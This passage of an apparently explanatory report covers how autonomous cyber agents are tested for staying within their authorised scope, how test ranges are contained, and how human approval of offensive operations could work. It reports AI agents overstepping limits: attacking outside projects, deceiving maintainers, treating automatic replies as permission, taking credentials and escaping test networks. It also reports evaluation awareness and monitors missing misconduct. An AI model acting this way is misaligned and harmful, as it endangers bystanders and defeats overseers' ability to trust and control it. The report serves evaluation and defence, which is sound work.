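Much smaller changes can also matter. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) compared a defender designed for varied networks with seven graph-based rivals, which process a network as a map of connections. The new defender scored −15.0 with ten machines and −15.8 with twelve. The rival that did best with ten machines scored −28.8 with ten but −50.3 with twelve, and the rival that did best with twelve scored −25.3 with twelve but −74.2 with ten. Results varied widely, but for these two rivals a difference of two machines could roughly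 double or triple the losses.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) attributes such failures partly to how earlier agents received their observations. Their developers had converted the map of the network into a list of numbers, which discarded most of the information about which machines were connected. Keeping the map helps prevent these failures. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports using copies of a single agent, without retraining, to defend parts of a network that differed in size and layout.

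Ondřej and colleagues tested an even simpler change. They trained attack agents on five versions of one company network that differed only in their addresses, then tested the agents on a sixth.

| Attack agent | Success on the new addresses |
|---|---|
| Random choice among valid actions | 6% |
| Reward-trained, with addresses in its observations | 0% (100% in training) |
| Reward-trained, with 150 practice episodes on the new network | 40% |
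| Small models trained on a language model's successful runs, guided by that model | 52% |
| Reward-trained, with machines described by role | 66% |
| Language model with a prompt and no extra training | 95% |

The agent that fell to 0% had tied its plan to particular addresses. In the simulator it only used up its 100 steps, but on a real network those steps could be actions against whoever now had the addresses. The agent that got practice episodes is no more reassuring, because an operator can't rehearse an attack 150 times on the opponent's network.

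The role-based agent transferred well because it identified machines by descriptions such as "a machine with remote login open" instead of by address. When several machines fitted a description, it typically picked one at random. This was harmless in NetSecGame, where they all belonged to the victim, but on a shared network one of them might belong to a clinic. Ignoring addresses helps an agent cope when they change, but it also removes a clue about who owns each machine. Success on unfamiliar networks is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent will avoid unintended targets.

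Changing the attacker also has a large effect. Rice and colleagues kept the CAGE 4 attacker's set of actions but made it move faster and do damage more often. Among the defenders, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. These losses grew about sixfold partly because the attacker was more destructive, and the total scores do not separate this from any worsening in the defenders' decisions.

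### From a simulator to a network with users

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) moved defensive agents trained in a simulator to a cyber range of 37 virtual machines running real software. An automated attacker worked for two hours at a time. In some episodes, simulated staff also exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. The defensive agent could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each action carried a penalty based on how important it was to keep that machine available.

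The researchers trained one version of their agent with perfect information and another with false alarms and missed attacks added at a rate of 1% for each kind of attack step. They also tested a fixed rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience reading security logs. The table gives average costs with simulated staff present. A "guided" attacker followed the fastest path to one server, and an "exploratory" attacker chose machines more randomly.

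| Defender | Guided: total cost | Guided: cost of defensive actions | Exploratory: total cost | Exploratory: cost of defensive actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Agent trained without errors | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with errors | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

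Against the guided attacker, doing nothing worked better than any of the automatic defenders. When staff were present, the automatic defenders' costs rose by 80% to 109%, mainly because ordinary work set off alerts and the defenders responded by disconnecting machines. Against the exploratory attacker, the increase was only 5% to 14%, perhaps because that attacker's scans already caused similar alerts.

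Adding random errors to the training cut total costs by 56% against the guided attacker and 40% against the exploratory one when staff were present. The agent became more cautious, waiting 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the version trained without errors. But random errors only roughly imitate the effects of people at work. With staff present, the false-alarm rate on the range was 3.3%, about three times the rate in training, and real false alarms cluster around particular people and programs. The results with staff present come from only five participants, three against one attacker and two against the other.

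Running real software revealed side effects that had not appeared in the simulator. Blocking a machine's traffic also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. Removing an account the attacker had taken over could break the machine, because it was usually the main administrator account. The simulated staff at first switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Some of the defender's commands never ran, although the system recorded them as successful. Nyberg and colleagues corrected or removed several of these problems before the final tests, so the results don't show their full effect.

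### Whether exercises teach agents that everything is a target

Developers also train language-model agents on capture-the-flag exercises. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a collection of 658 such exercises. Training on 486 recorded runs raised models' scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three benchmarks of similar exercises.

In a typical exercise, the organisers put every reachable machine there for the attacker to use. An agent that has succeeded in many such exercises might learn to treat anything it can reach as part of the task, and do the same on a real network. The way developers select training examples could strengthen this habit. Ondřej and colleagues trained part of one agent on 13,109 actions, all of which came from winning runs and had changed something in the simulated network. This selection would have excluded decisions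 to leave a machine alone, because they change nothing.

The competing explanation is a bad prompt. The 2026 incidents cannot separate the effects of training and prompting, because the agents often had both experience of hacking tasks and incomplete instructions. Researchers could better separate them by training one copy of a model on ordinary exercises and another on the same exercises with forbidden machines added and a penalty for entering them. They would then give both copies a new task with a forbidden machine within reach, sometimes using a vague prompt and sometimes one that fully states the scope.

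| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both copies stray equally with the vague prompt, and neither strays with the complete one | The prompt |
| The copy trained on ordinary exercises strays more with either prompt | The training |
| It strays more only with the vague prompt | Training fills the gaps that the prompt leaves |

The researchers would have to count only runs in which the agent was capable of entering the forbidden machine, since an agent that lacks the skill to do so can look restrained. They should also include an ordinary task, such as repairing a company's server, to see whether the habit carries over from exercises.

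Published results support parts of both explanations. Claude models behaved very differently in identical situations, so the prompt cannot be the whole cause, but those models differ in far more than their experience of exercises. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders far less often when they ran with the prompts and software of its public products, which suggests that the instructions or software were the cause rather than the training. The CTF-Dojo study measured its agents' success at exercises, not whether they avoided unintended targets. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published the comparison described here, and until someone does, the hypothesis is plausible but untested.

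### Why realistic tests can mislead an agent

More realistic exercises should give a better estimate of what a model could do in an actual attack. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls challenges in the style of hacking competitions "often unrealistic" and describes a move to scenarios that closely resemble real operations. But each detail that test designers copy from real systems becomes less useful for telling a real system from a test.

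Suppose 99 of every 100 networks in which an agent works are tests, and every real network has a valid security certificate. If only 1% of the tests also have one, an agent that sees a certificate should estimate about a 50% chance that the network is a test. If designers add certificates to half of the tests, that chance rises to about 98%. The agent would be reasoning correctly in both cases, but if it attacked every network with a certificate in the second case, about one in 50 of those attacks would hit a real organisation.

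These figures are invented and don't show how strongly actual agents expect a test. In 2026, some models did explain away evidence that they were on a real network. But when Anthropic showed Mythos 5 stronger evidence, its statements about its surroundings changed much more than its actions, so correcting an agent's beliefs may not be enough. A safer approach is to require the same restraint in tests as in real operations. An agent that loses points for entering an unlisted machine, even in an obvious simulation, has less reason to work out whether the machine is real.

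### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Varied networks | More training, such as 331,000 episodes for the role-based attack agent | Strong for success on new networks, but not for sparing outsiders |
| Simulated bystanders, with a penalty for harming them | Someone must model ordinary activity and put a price on interrupting it | Indirect: adding false alarms and missed attacks to training cut costs by 40% to 56% on the range |
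| Emulation (running real software on virtual machines) | Time and maintenance | Good for exposing hidden side effects, but few studies train agents this way |
| Episodes in which stopping is correct | Designers must know when stopping is right, and too many such episodes teach the agent to give up | Indirect: permission to stop helped in Anthropic's replays, which involved no retraining |

Training on varied networks has the best experimental support, but on its own it could increase the danger, because it makes an attack agent effective in more places without teaching it to take account of who owns a machine. Simulated bystanders would teach that, and a first version need not take much work. Researchers can already change the machines and rewards in NetSecGame through its configuration files, so they could add a second company's machines and deduct points for entering them. Making the bystanders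 varied enough would be harder. The simulated staff on Nyberg and colleagues' range followed fixed schedules, and an agent trained with them might learn to spare only people who follow such schedules.

Emulation is too slow for most training. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents on 2 million simulated steps. On the range, the defender checked for new events every 30 seconds, so the same number of steps would take almost two years on one copy of the network. They suggest training in a simulator first and then refining the agent with data from the real network. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking early that a simulator's observations, actions and rewards match those of real or emulated systems. This would expose an action that blinds the defender early enough to keep the agent from learning to rely on it.

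Mujtaba and colleagues adjust a trained agent while it runs, which avoids retraining it. They combine its usual preferences among actions with those of a second policy that favours the operator's priorities, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the second policy's weight. They report that this worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines, whereas performance collapsed on the larger ones when they built the same priorities into the training reward. Their priorities concerned certain important servers. An operator could use the same method to protect bystanders, but only if the second policy can recognise them.

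## Testing whether the system stays within its limits

Most tests of cyber agents measure what an agent can break into. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network, tests whether a model can take control of a fictional research company's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results don't show whether the agents would stay out of a neighbouring company's systems. A test of that needs a forbidden system that the agent is able to enter and has a reason to enter, and the agent passes if it stays out.

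### A test plan for scope

The tester first writes a claim precise enough that a test result could refute it. For the Tarnwick Freight exercise, the claim might be that this version of the agent, with this prompt and surrounding software, engages a system outside the eleven permitted addresses in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. "The agent respects its scope" is too vague because it leaves out the version, the event to count and the rate.

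A claim that the system stays within its limits has to be about its actions, because a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what it will do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment in July when Claude Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a stranger's project. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own work, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in conditions where they said this would harm real people.

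The next step is to put forbidden but tempting systems into a closed range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "honeypot" test that does this. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and hid a second flag in the software around the exercise, outside the agent's task. Reaching it took about as much skill as one of the benchmark's easier tasks. That difficulty is sensible because an agent that cannot enter a decoy will stay out whether or not it respects its limits. A tester can check the difficulty by giving another copy of the agent permission to attack the decoy. The decoys should also tempt the agent in different ways. They could include a firm with a similar name, a supplier that the target shares with other customers, and a public software project. OpenAI planted only two services, both part of the test's own infrastructure.

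The tester then varies the wording and difficulty, preferably one at a time. For AISI, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues used a language model to write 100 scenarios in which the agent faced a hard exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). The standard instructions listed the permitted networks. With these instructions, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs across ten scenarios where it had often done so in early testing. Adding one line saying that anything not listed was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49. Testing only one wording would have missed this difference. Even a direct prohibition can fail. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to Mythos 5's summary telling it not to attack, in addition to the 16 edits, and it still attacked in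 3 of 25 samples.

Some tasks should have no solution within the scope, so that the tester can see what the agent does when every permitted route has failed. Such tasks are a flaw in a capability test, and AISI now checks for them. The tester also needs solvable tasks, because an agent that gives up immediately would pass every unsolvable one. OpenAI's honeypot tasks were close to unsolvable, and Astra legitimately captured the flag in only 1.3% of them.

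The plan also has to say what counts as a crossing. Souly and colleagues divided the attack into five stages, the first two of which have no effect outside the exercise. A scope test could count them like this:

| Stage | Effect on outsiders | Count as |
|---|---|---|
| Research on an outside project and its maintainer | None | Near miss, if the agent has picked them as a target |
| Building and trying out the attack locally | None | Near miss |
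| Creating a false identity on an outside service | Yes | Crossing |
| Influencing the person who reviews the code | Yes | Crossing |
| Delivering malicious code | Yes | Crossing |

Near misses are worth counting because they show when only a lack of skill or time kept an agent within its limits. Many of Astra's runs ended when it could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs from opening accounts. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their figures for the later stages as lower bounds.

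"Cheating" is too broad a category for measuring how often an agent enters unintended computers. AISI defines it as any out-of-scope or prohibited action that an agent takes to achieve its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, but these include searching for answers online and guessing solutions, and a guess does not involve entering another computer.

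Asking for permission is desirable, but the tester has to decide what answer the agent will get. In AISI's test, the surrounding software answered every question with the same automatic message, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. This message is the default in software that many testers use. In the ten provocative scenarios, Astra asked about a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the message as permission in 44%, sometimes after observing that no person had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Testers would do better to refuse in some runs, approve in others and leave the question unanswered in the rest, because an agent that obeys a clear refusal but exploits a vague reply needs a different fix from one that ignores both.

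Finally, the tester repeats the whole test after any change to the model, its training data, the prompt, the surrounding software or the task. According to The Decoder, AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Some scenarios should stay the same so that results can be compared, and others should be new because a developer can train an agent to avoid familiar decoys. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match its honeypot test, though it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally.

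### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra counted

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date shortly before releasing it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. AISI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, but the published figures measure different things.

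| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, results in OpenAI's system card | Runs with out-of-scope attacks, when the instructions did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) | – |
| AISI, results in OpenAI's system card | The same, when the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | – |
| AISI, its own later report | Runs that reached the stage of delivering malicious code | 29.2% | 6.3% |
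| OpenAI, honeypots | Runs with a substantial attack on a planted service | 0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI, warnings | Runs in which the model tried to get around a barrier such as an access refusal | 19% | 64% |
| OpenAI, simulated office use | Severe flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 34 | 73 |

The figures 29.2% and 6.3% come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which describes them as rates of completed attacks. Souly and colleagues round them to 29% and 6% and count attempts to deliver the code, including some that the simulated maintainer blocked. GPT-5.5 made no such attempts, but it was tested in fewer scenarios.

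The 12% and the 29.2% both come from AISI's work on Astra, but the test changed between them. The higher figure covers only the most severe stage, so a looser count can't explain the difference. In these simulations, a second language model simulates the agent's environment by making up the result of every command. Souly and colleagues made this simulator more realistic after early testing, for example by giving it tools for details it had got wrong and more chances to redo a faulty reply. If Astra had attacked mainly because it noticed such faults, fixing them should have lowered the rate. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because other features of the test may have changed too.

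AISI and OpenAI may rank the models differently because the forbidden systems in their tests were different. OpenAI's honeypots were services next to the exercise, like those its agents had abused before the Hugging Face attack, while AISI's scenarios offered software projects on a simulated internet. A model can learn to respect one kind of boundary and not the other. AISI's attack also had many stages, so Sol may have seemed restrained partly because it lacked the skill to reach the last one in time.

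If the models suspected they were being tested, that could have affected the two results in opposite directions. A model may attack the people in an exercise because it thinks they are simulated and nobody will be hurt, and AISI believes this may explain some of Astra's attacks. It may also behave better than usual if it thinks someone is grading its conduct. OpenAI acknowledges both effects in its system card. In the honeypot test, however, Astra's reasoning about the evaluation seemed to focus mostly on whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built.

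The office simulation is the broadest evidence for OpenAI's claim. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, replayed the last step with each model and used an automatic monitor to flag misconduct. Astra drew 34 flags and Sol drew 73. If the two models misbehaved equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 such comparisons. But Astra still crosses boundaries. In one flagged case, it was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. It also drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

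OpenAI's claim is therefore fair for the restrictions it tested, but too broad as a general statement about scope. AISI's result is more relevant to a weapon that can reach the internet. AISI's tests and OpenAI's honeypot test both ran without the filters that normally block attacks in OpenAI's products, and both organizations caution that the results do not describe ordinary use. A military weapon would presumably also lack such filters, because they would block its attacks.

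Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another comparison from OpenAI's launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The test that produced these figures is unconfirmed.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system crosses the line in a fraction p of its runs, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean record leaves open is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

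highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Runs, all clean | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 122 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

AISI's July exercise had 122 runs. Even if no model had acted outside the test in any of them, the true rate of such behavior could have been as high as 2.4%. Five of the seven models never acted outside the test, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. A model with the same rate would still have about a 12% chance of staying within the test for nine runs, so the exercise cannot show that each of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

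OpenAI's honeypot result is stronger. The system card reports that in that test, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. Even a single case would round to 0.2% only if there were at least about 400 runs. If all the figures come from the same runs, an attack rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

A tester needs 2,995 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. One crossing raises the requirement to about 4,740 runs, provided the tester allowed for it in advance. Repeating the test until it comes out clean is not legitimate, because a system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single batch of 2,995 runs but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten batches. If the developers repair the system after a crossing, the count starts again from zero because the repaired system is a new one.

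Repeating long exercises is expensive. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years of running time, although many can run at once. AISI's supply-chain test saves time by starting each run with a summary of earlier failed attempts, like the summaries that replace an agent's full history when that history grows too long. But a test that starts this way cannot measure how often an agent would reach that situation by itself.

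A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. Over 1,000 independent operations, it gives a 63% chance of at least one unintended engagement. If a program copied itself to 10,000 machines, and each copy were as likely to engage an unintended target as a single test run, it would cause about ten unintended engagements.

Test runs are rarely independent. In July, one of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. Repeating a scenario also makes runs dependent, though less strongly, because runs that start from the same situation tend to end the same way. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their results are. With 100 scenarios and five runs of each, r = 0.5 reduces 500 runs to the equivalent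 of 167. If no run failed, the results would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.8%, instead of 0.6%.

An average can also hide dangerous scenarios. Anthropic's six bad runs, about 1 in 23,500, came from only three exercises, and most of the other runs never put the model in a comparable position. In the replays that began near its attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack about 69% of the time. The risk of the next operation depends on how often the weapon will meet such a situation and what it does then, so neither number measures that risk. A tester should therefore publish the results for each scenario and highlight the worst. The tester also needs many different scenarios. Even if testing always revealed when a scenario was dangerous, the tester would need about 300 scenarios without a failure, drawn at random from the situations the weapon will face, to show that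 fewer than 1 in 100 are dangerous.

### Keeping the test away from outsiders

A scope test gives an agent reasons to leave its permitted area, so the tester must assume that the agent will get out in some runs. AISI concluded after its July incident that containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries.

Souly and colleagues used the safest arrangement, in which another model generates the reply to each command and nothing runs on a real system. This is less realistic, since the agent may notice mistakes in the generated replies. A range of real software on virtual machines is more realistic, but it needs a network that denies all outside access by default. Internet access used to be standard in such tests, but AISI now requires a positive reason for granting it. If agents need to download tools, staff can copy the tools into the range beforehand.

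Denying internet access also limits the harm from mistakes in the test setup. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off. A configuration error in the range's router still let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking in. The error spoiled part of the measurement but exposed no one outside the test, unlike the open connection in Irregular's exercises.

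Staff also have to verify every network path before the agent starts, and a diagram or a partner company's assurance isn't enough. They should try to connect to outside systems from each machine in the range, and repeat the check after every change to the set-up. The checks should cover services that support the test, such as package stores, logging and name lookup, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service. AISI has used advanced models to search its own research platform for configuration errors, and similar searches could supplement these checks. Staff should also erase accounts, files and messages between runs, to protect outsiders and keep the runs independent.

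The last layer is live monitoring, and AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block an out-of-scope action during a run. The list of permitted addresses is still the most dependable check, because a monitor that judges the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct.

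### What American defence rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber tools from its testing requirements. The department says other policies govern these tools, but it is unconfirmed whether any of them requires developers to show that a tool stays within its scope. It is also unconfirmed whether the department's guidance on testing AI-enabled systems applies to cyber tools.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, and that update would be an obvious place to add such a requirement, though deleting the exemption would not be enough. Testers at a missile range can see whether a missile lands inside the fence, but a rule for cyber weapons would have to specify which systems stand in for bystanders, what counts as crossing a limit, how often that is acceptable and which software changes require a new test.

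### What a clean test cannot show

A test covers only the kinds of network that its builders included. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or old systems. Its machines have automatic protection, but there are no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI lists these gaps because they affect how far the result applies to real companies, and some would matter even more in a test of scope. A weapon is most likely to encounter bystanders in shared cloud services and among ordinary users, so an agent could pass in a range that lacks both simply because there were no bystanders to hit.

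Opponents also adapt, which makes the statistics less reliable as well as the tests less realistic. The calculations above assume that operations resemble a random draw from the test scenarios, but an opponent can learn which situation confuses the weapon and create it every time. The failure rate in the worst scenario then matters more than the average. OpenAI's system card shows that deliberate attacks can still succeed. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could redirect Astra towards harmful actions, using 1,810 attacks collected in contests earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27% for Sol. An opponent would not be limited to a fixed collection of attacks and could keep devising new ones against the weapon itself.

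Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's character in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the reconstruction, but they think part of its improvement over earlier Claude models may come from a greater awareness that it might be being tested. OpenAI tried to allow for this in its office simulation by removing every task in which Astra's or Sol's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so suspicion stated in the reasoning doesn't explain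 the difference, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Bad behaviour in an obvious simulation still deserves attention. Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated, citing evidence that proved nothing, such as a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them pointed towards a simulation. A model that reasons this way may mistake a real network for a test and behave there as it does in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence when a model crosses its limits, even if the model says that nothing around it is real.

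Tests built from past incidents also tend to find only known failures. AISI modelled its scenarios on the summer's attacks, and OpenAI modelled its honeypots on the tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody had planned a test for 1,200 agents meeting on an improvised message board before it happened. OpenAI has since added tests for unwanted contact between agents, but acknowledges that none measures contact between agents working for the same user, which it has already seen in internal testing.

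## Human approval and supervision of offensive operations

A weapon that has passed its scope tests can still meet a situation that the tests did not include. A person who must approve its actions may catch a resulting mistake, but only if the software pauses for approval at the right moment and shows the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Planners have to decide when it will pause and what it will show before the operation starts.

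### Five decisions for a person

A person can decide on the target and method, whether to take each irreversible step or depart from the plan, and when to end the operation. The table shows these decisions for a hypothetical case in which an agency wants to disable a server that a criminal group uses to collect ransom payments.

| Decision | What the person must see | A reason to say no |
|---|---|---|
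| Target | The address, the evidence of who controls it, the date of the last check, and who else uses the machine | The evidence is two months old |
| Method | Every system the weapon will enter or change, how far it can spread, and any less harmful alternative | The route runs through a hosting company that also serves a clinic |
| Irreversible step | The exact action, the present state of the target, and what will be lost for good | The server holds the only copy of a victim's files |
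| Departure from the plan | What has changed, what the original approval covered, and the option of stopping | The group has moved to a server whose owner nobody knows |
| End of the operation | Proof of the result, known harm to others, and a list of copies, accounts and passwords left behind | Two copies of the program have not reported back |

Separate software should fetch the registration record or network data and show it to the approver next to the agent's summary, so that the evidence does not come only from the agent requesting approval. An agent that needs permission to finish its task could deceive its operator, as Claude Mythos 5 deceived the maintainers of a stranger's project in AISI's July exercise.

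Planners also need a rule for when no one answers a request for approval, since GPT-6 Astra often took an automatic reply as permission in AISI's tests. If the approver is away or the connection fails, the software should treat the missing answer as a refusal.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, gives a public example of several of these decisions. It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. Standard templates will govern how companies identify targets. The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone,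 or to amount to a use of force under international law.

A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop, notify the government and carry out "minimization procedures", which in American surveillance practice restrict what agencies keep and share about US persons. The memorandum's examples of wrong targets are a US person, a system in the United States and a system that a US person controls. The duty to stop also covers a foreign clinic's server that the approval did not include, although the memorandum doesn't give such an example. The duty begins only when the company discovers the error, which can take months, as it did when Anthropic found its January 2026 intrusion in August.

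### What the law of war requires

Three rules govern attacks in an armed conflict. Distinction allows attacks on military targets and forbids them on civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. None of these rules requires a person to approve every action, but people remain responsible for complying with them even when software selects the targets.

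To satisfy the principle of distinction, a commander needs good grounds to believe that the targets the software selects on this network will be military. A high test score on another network is weak evidence of that. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, warns that the reasoning of autonomous systems can be brittle, so that changing a detail in the input changes the output arbitrarily.

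Proportionality is harder to delegate because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A commander who approves a class of targets has to consider the one whose attack would harm civilians most. For example, an order might let software disable any of 40 servers that relay an opponent's messages, one of which also connects ambulance crews to their dispatcher. The average civilian harm across the 40 would be low, but attacking that one server could still be unlawful.

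Precaution requires the planner to check the target before the attack and choose the less harmful of two equally useful methods. During the attack, someone must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If nobody is watching, the software has to recognise the signs and stop. The agents in the 2026 tests often recognised such signs and carried on.

Margulies sorts the precautions for autonomous cyber agents into four groups:

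- reconnaissance, which includes mapping an opponent's network before any crisis;
- coordination, in which an agent relies on more than one algorithm or sensor and other systems keep watch on it;
- repairs to damage the operation has caused, including damage in uninvolved countries;
- regular review of how the agent performs in the field.

He would also apply a duty of precaution outside armed conflict, to both self-defence and countermeasures. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. He accepts that this duty is partly a proposal for what the law should be. A state that took the precautions would get some leeway if its response caused slightly too much harm.

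Most cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where the rules of military necessity, distinction and proportionality do not strictly apply. According to *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022), the Pentagon uses these rules to guide its cyber operations even then. This is a policy, which the Pentagon could change without a change in the law.

Legal review of a new weapon comes before the approval of any operation that uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons under its own rules, and the Air Force's rules cover cyber capabilities.

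A missile has a fixed design that the reviewer can study, but a language-model agent can change. The reviewer should therefore see scope tests of the exact version that will go into service, and the approval should lapse whenever a change calls for new tests. This review covers the weapon in general, so somebody still has to judge each use of it.

### Whether approval in advance is enough

Margulies argues that a state may have to plan its precautions before an incident, because there may be no time to do so once it begins. On this view, a person can exercise control by choosing the target, training the agent, setting its limits and arranging for other systems to monitor it. The agent can then act without further approval.

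Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, call meaningful human control "largely an illusion" in a conflict at machine speed. They argue that an operator doesn't have time to understand the data behind a machine's choice and is there mainly to take the blame. They cite reports that Israeli operators sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender before authorising a lethal strike. This evidence is second-hand and concerns physical attacks. It is also at least as strong an argument against hurried approval during an operation as against careful approval beforehand. The remedies they propose are technical, such as automatic circuit breakers.

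The two sides disagree less about speed than about what a person can know in advance. An approval needs an expiry date because it is sound only while the facts behind it remain true. In an invented example, an approved list has 50 addresses, each with a 0.5% chance of changing hands in any week. The chance that at least one has a new owner is about 3.5% after one day and 87% after eight weeks.

Whether advance approval is enough depends on the method as much as the date. A planner can examine a fixed program and trace the systems it will pass through, but an agent that finds its own route may choose one nobody had considered when the approver signed, as Mythos 5 did when it published a package to a public registry. Advance approval is therefore enough for a short operation with a verified target and a known method. An agent that searches for targets or invents methods should have to request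 approval again when it finds a new target or method.

### How many people approval takes

An approval rule has to fit the number of people available. If a weapon takes 600 consequential actions an hour and a person needs 45 seconds to review each one, reviewing an hour's actions takes 7.5 hours of work, so keeping up requires at least eight people working almost without pause. If only the 5% of actions that are irreversible or go outside an approved list need approval, there are 30 requests an hour, which one person can review in 22.5 minutes.

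| What needs approval | Requests an hour | Time for each | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action | 600 | 45 seconds | 7.5 |
| Irreversible or off-list actions (5%) | 30 | 45 seconds | 0.4 |
| The same, on a confusing network (15%) | 90 | 45 seconds | 1.1 |
| Irreversible or off-list actions, with an ownership check | 30 | 5 minutes | 2.5 |

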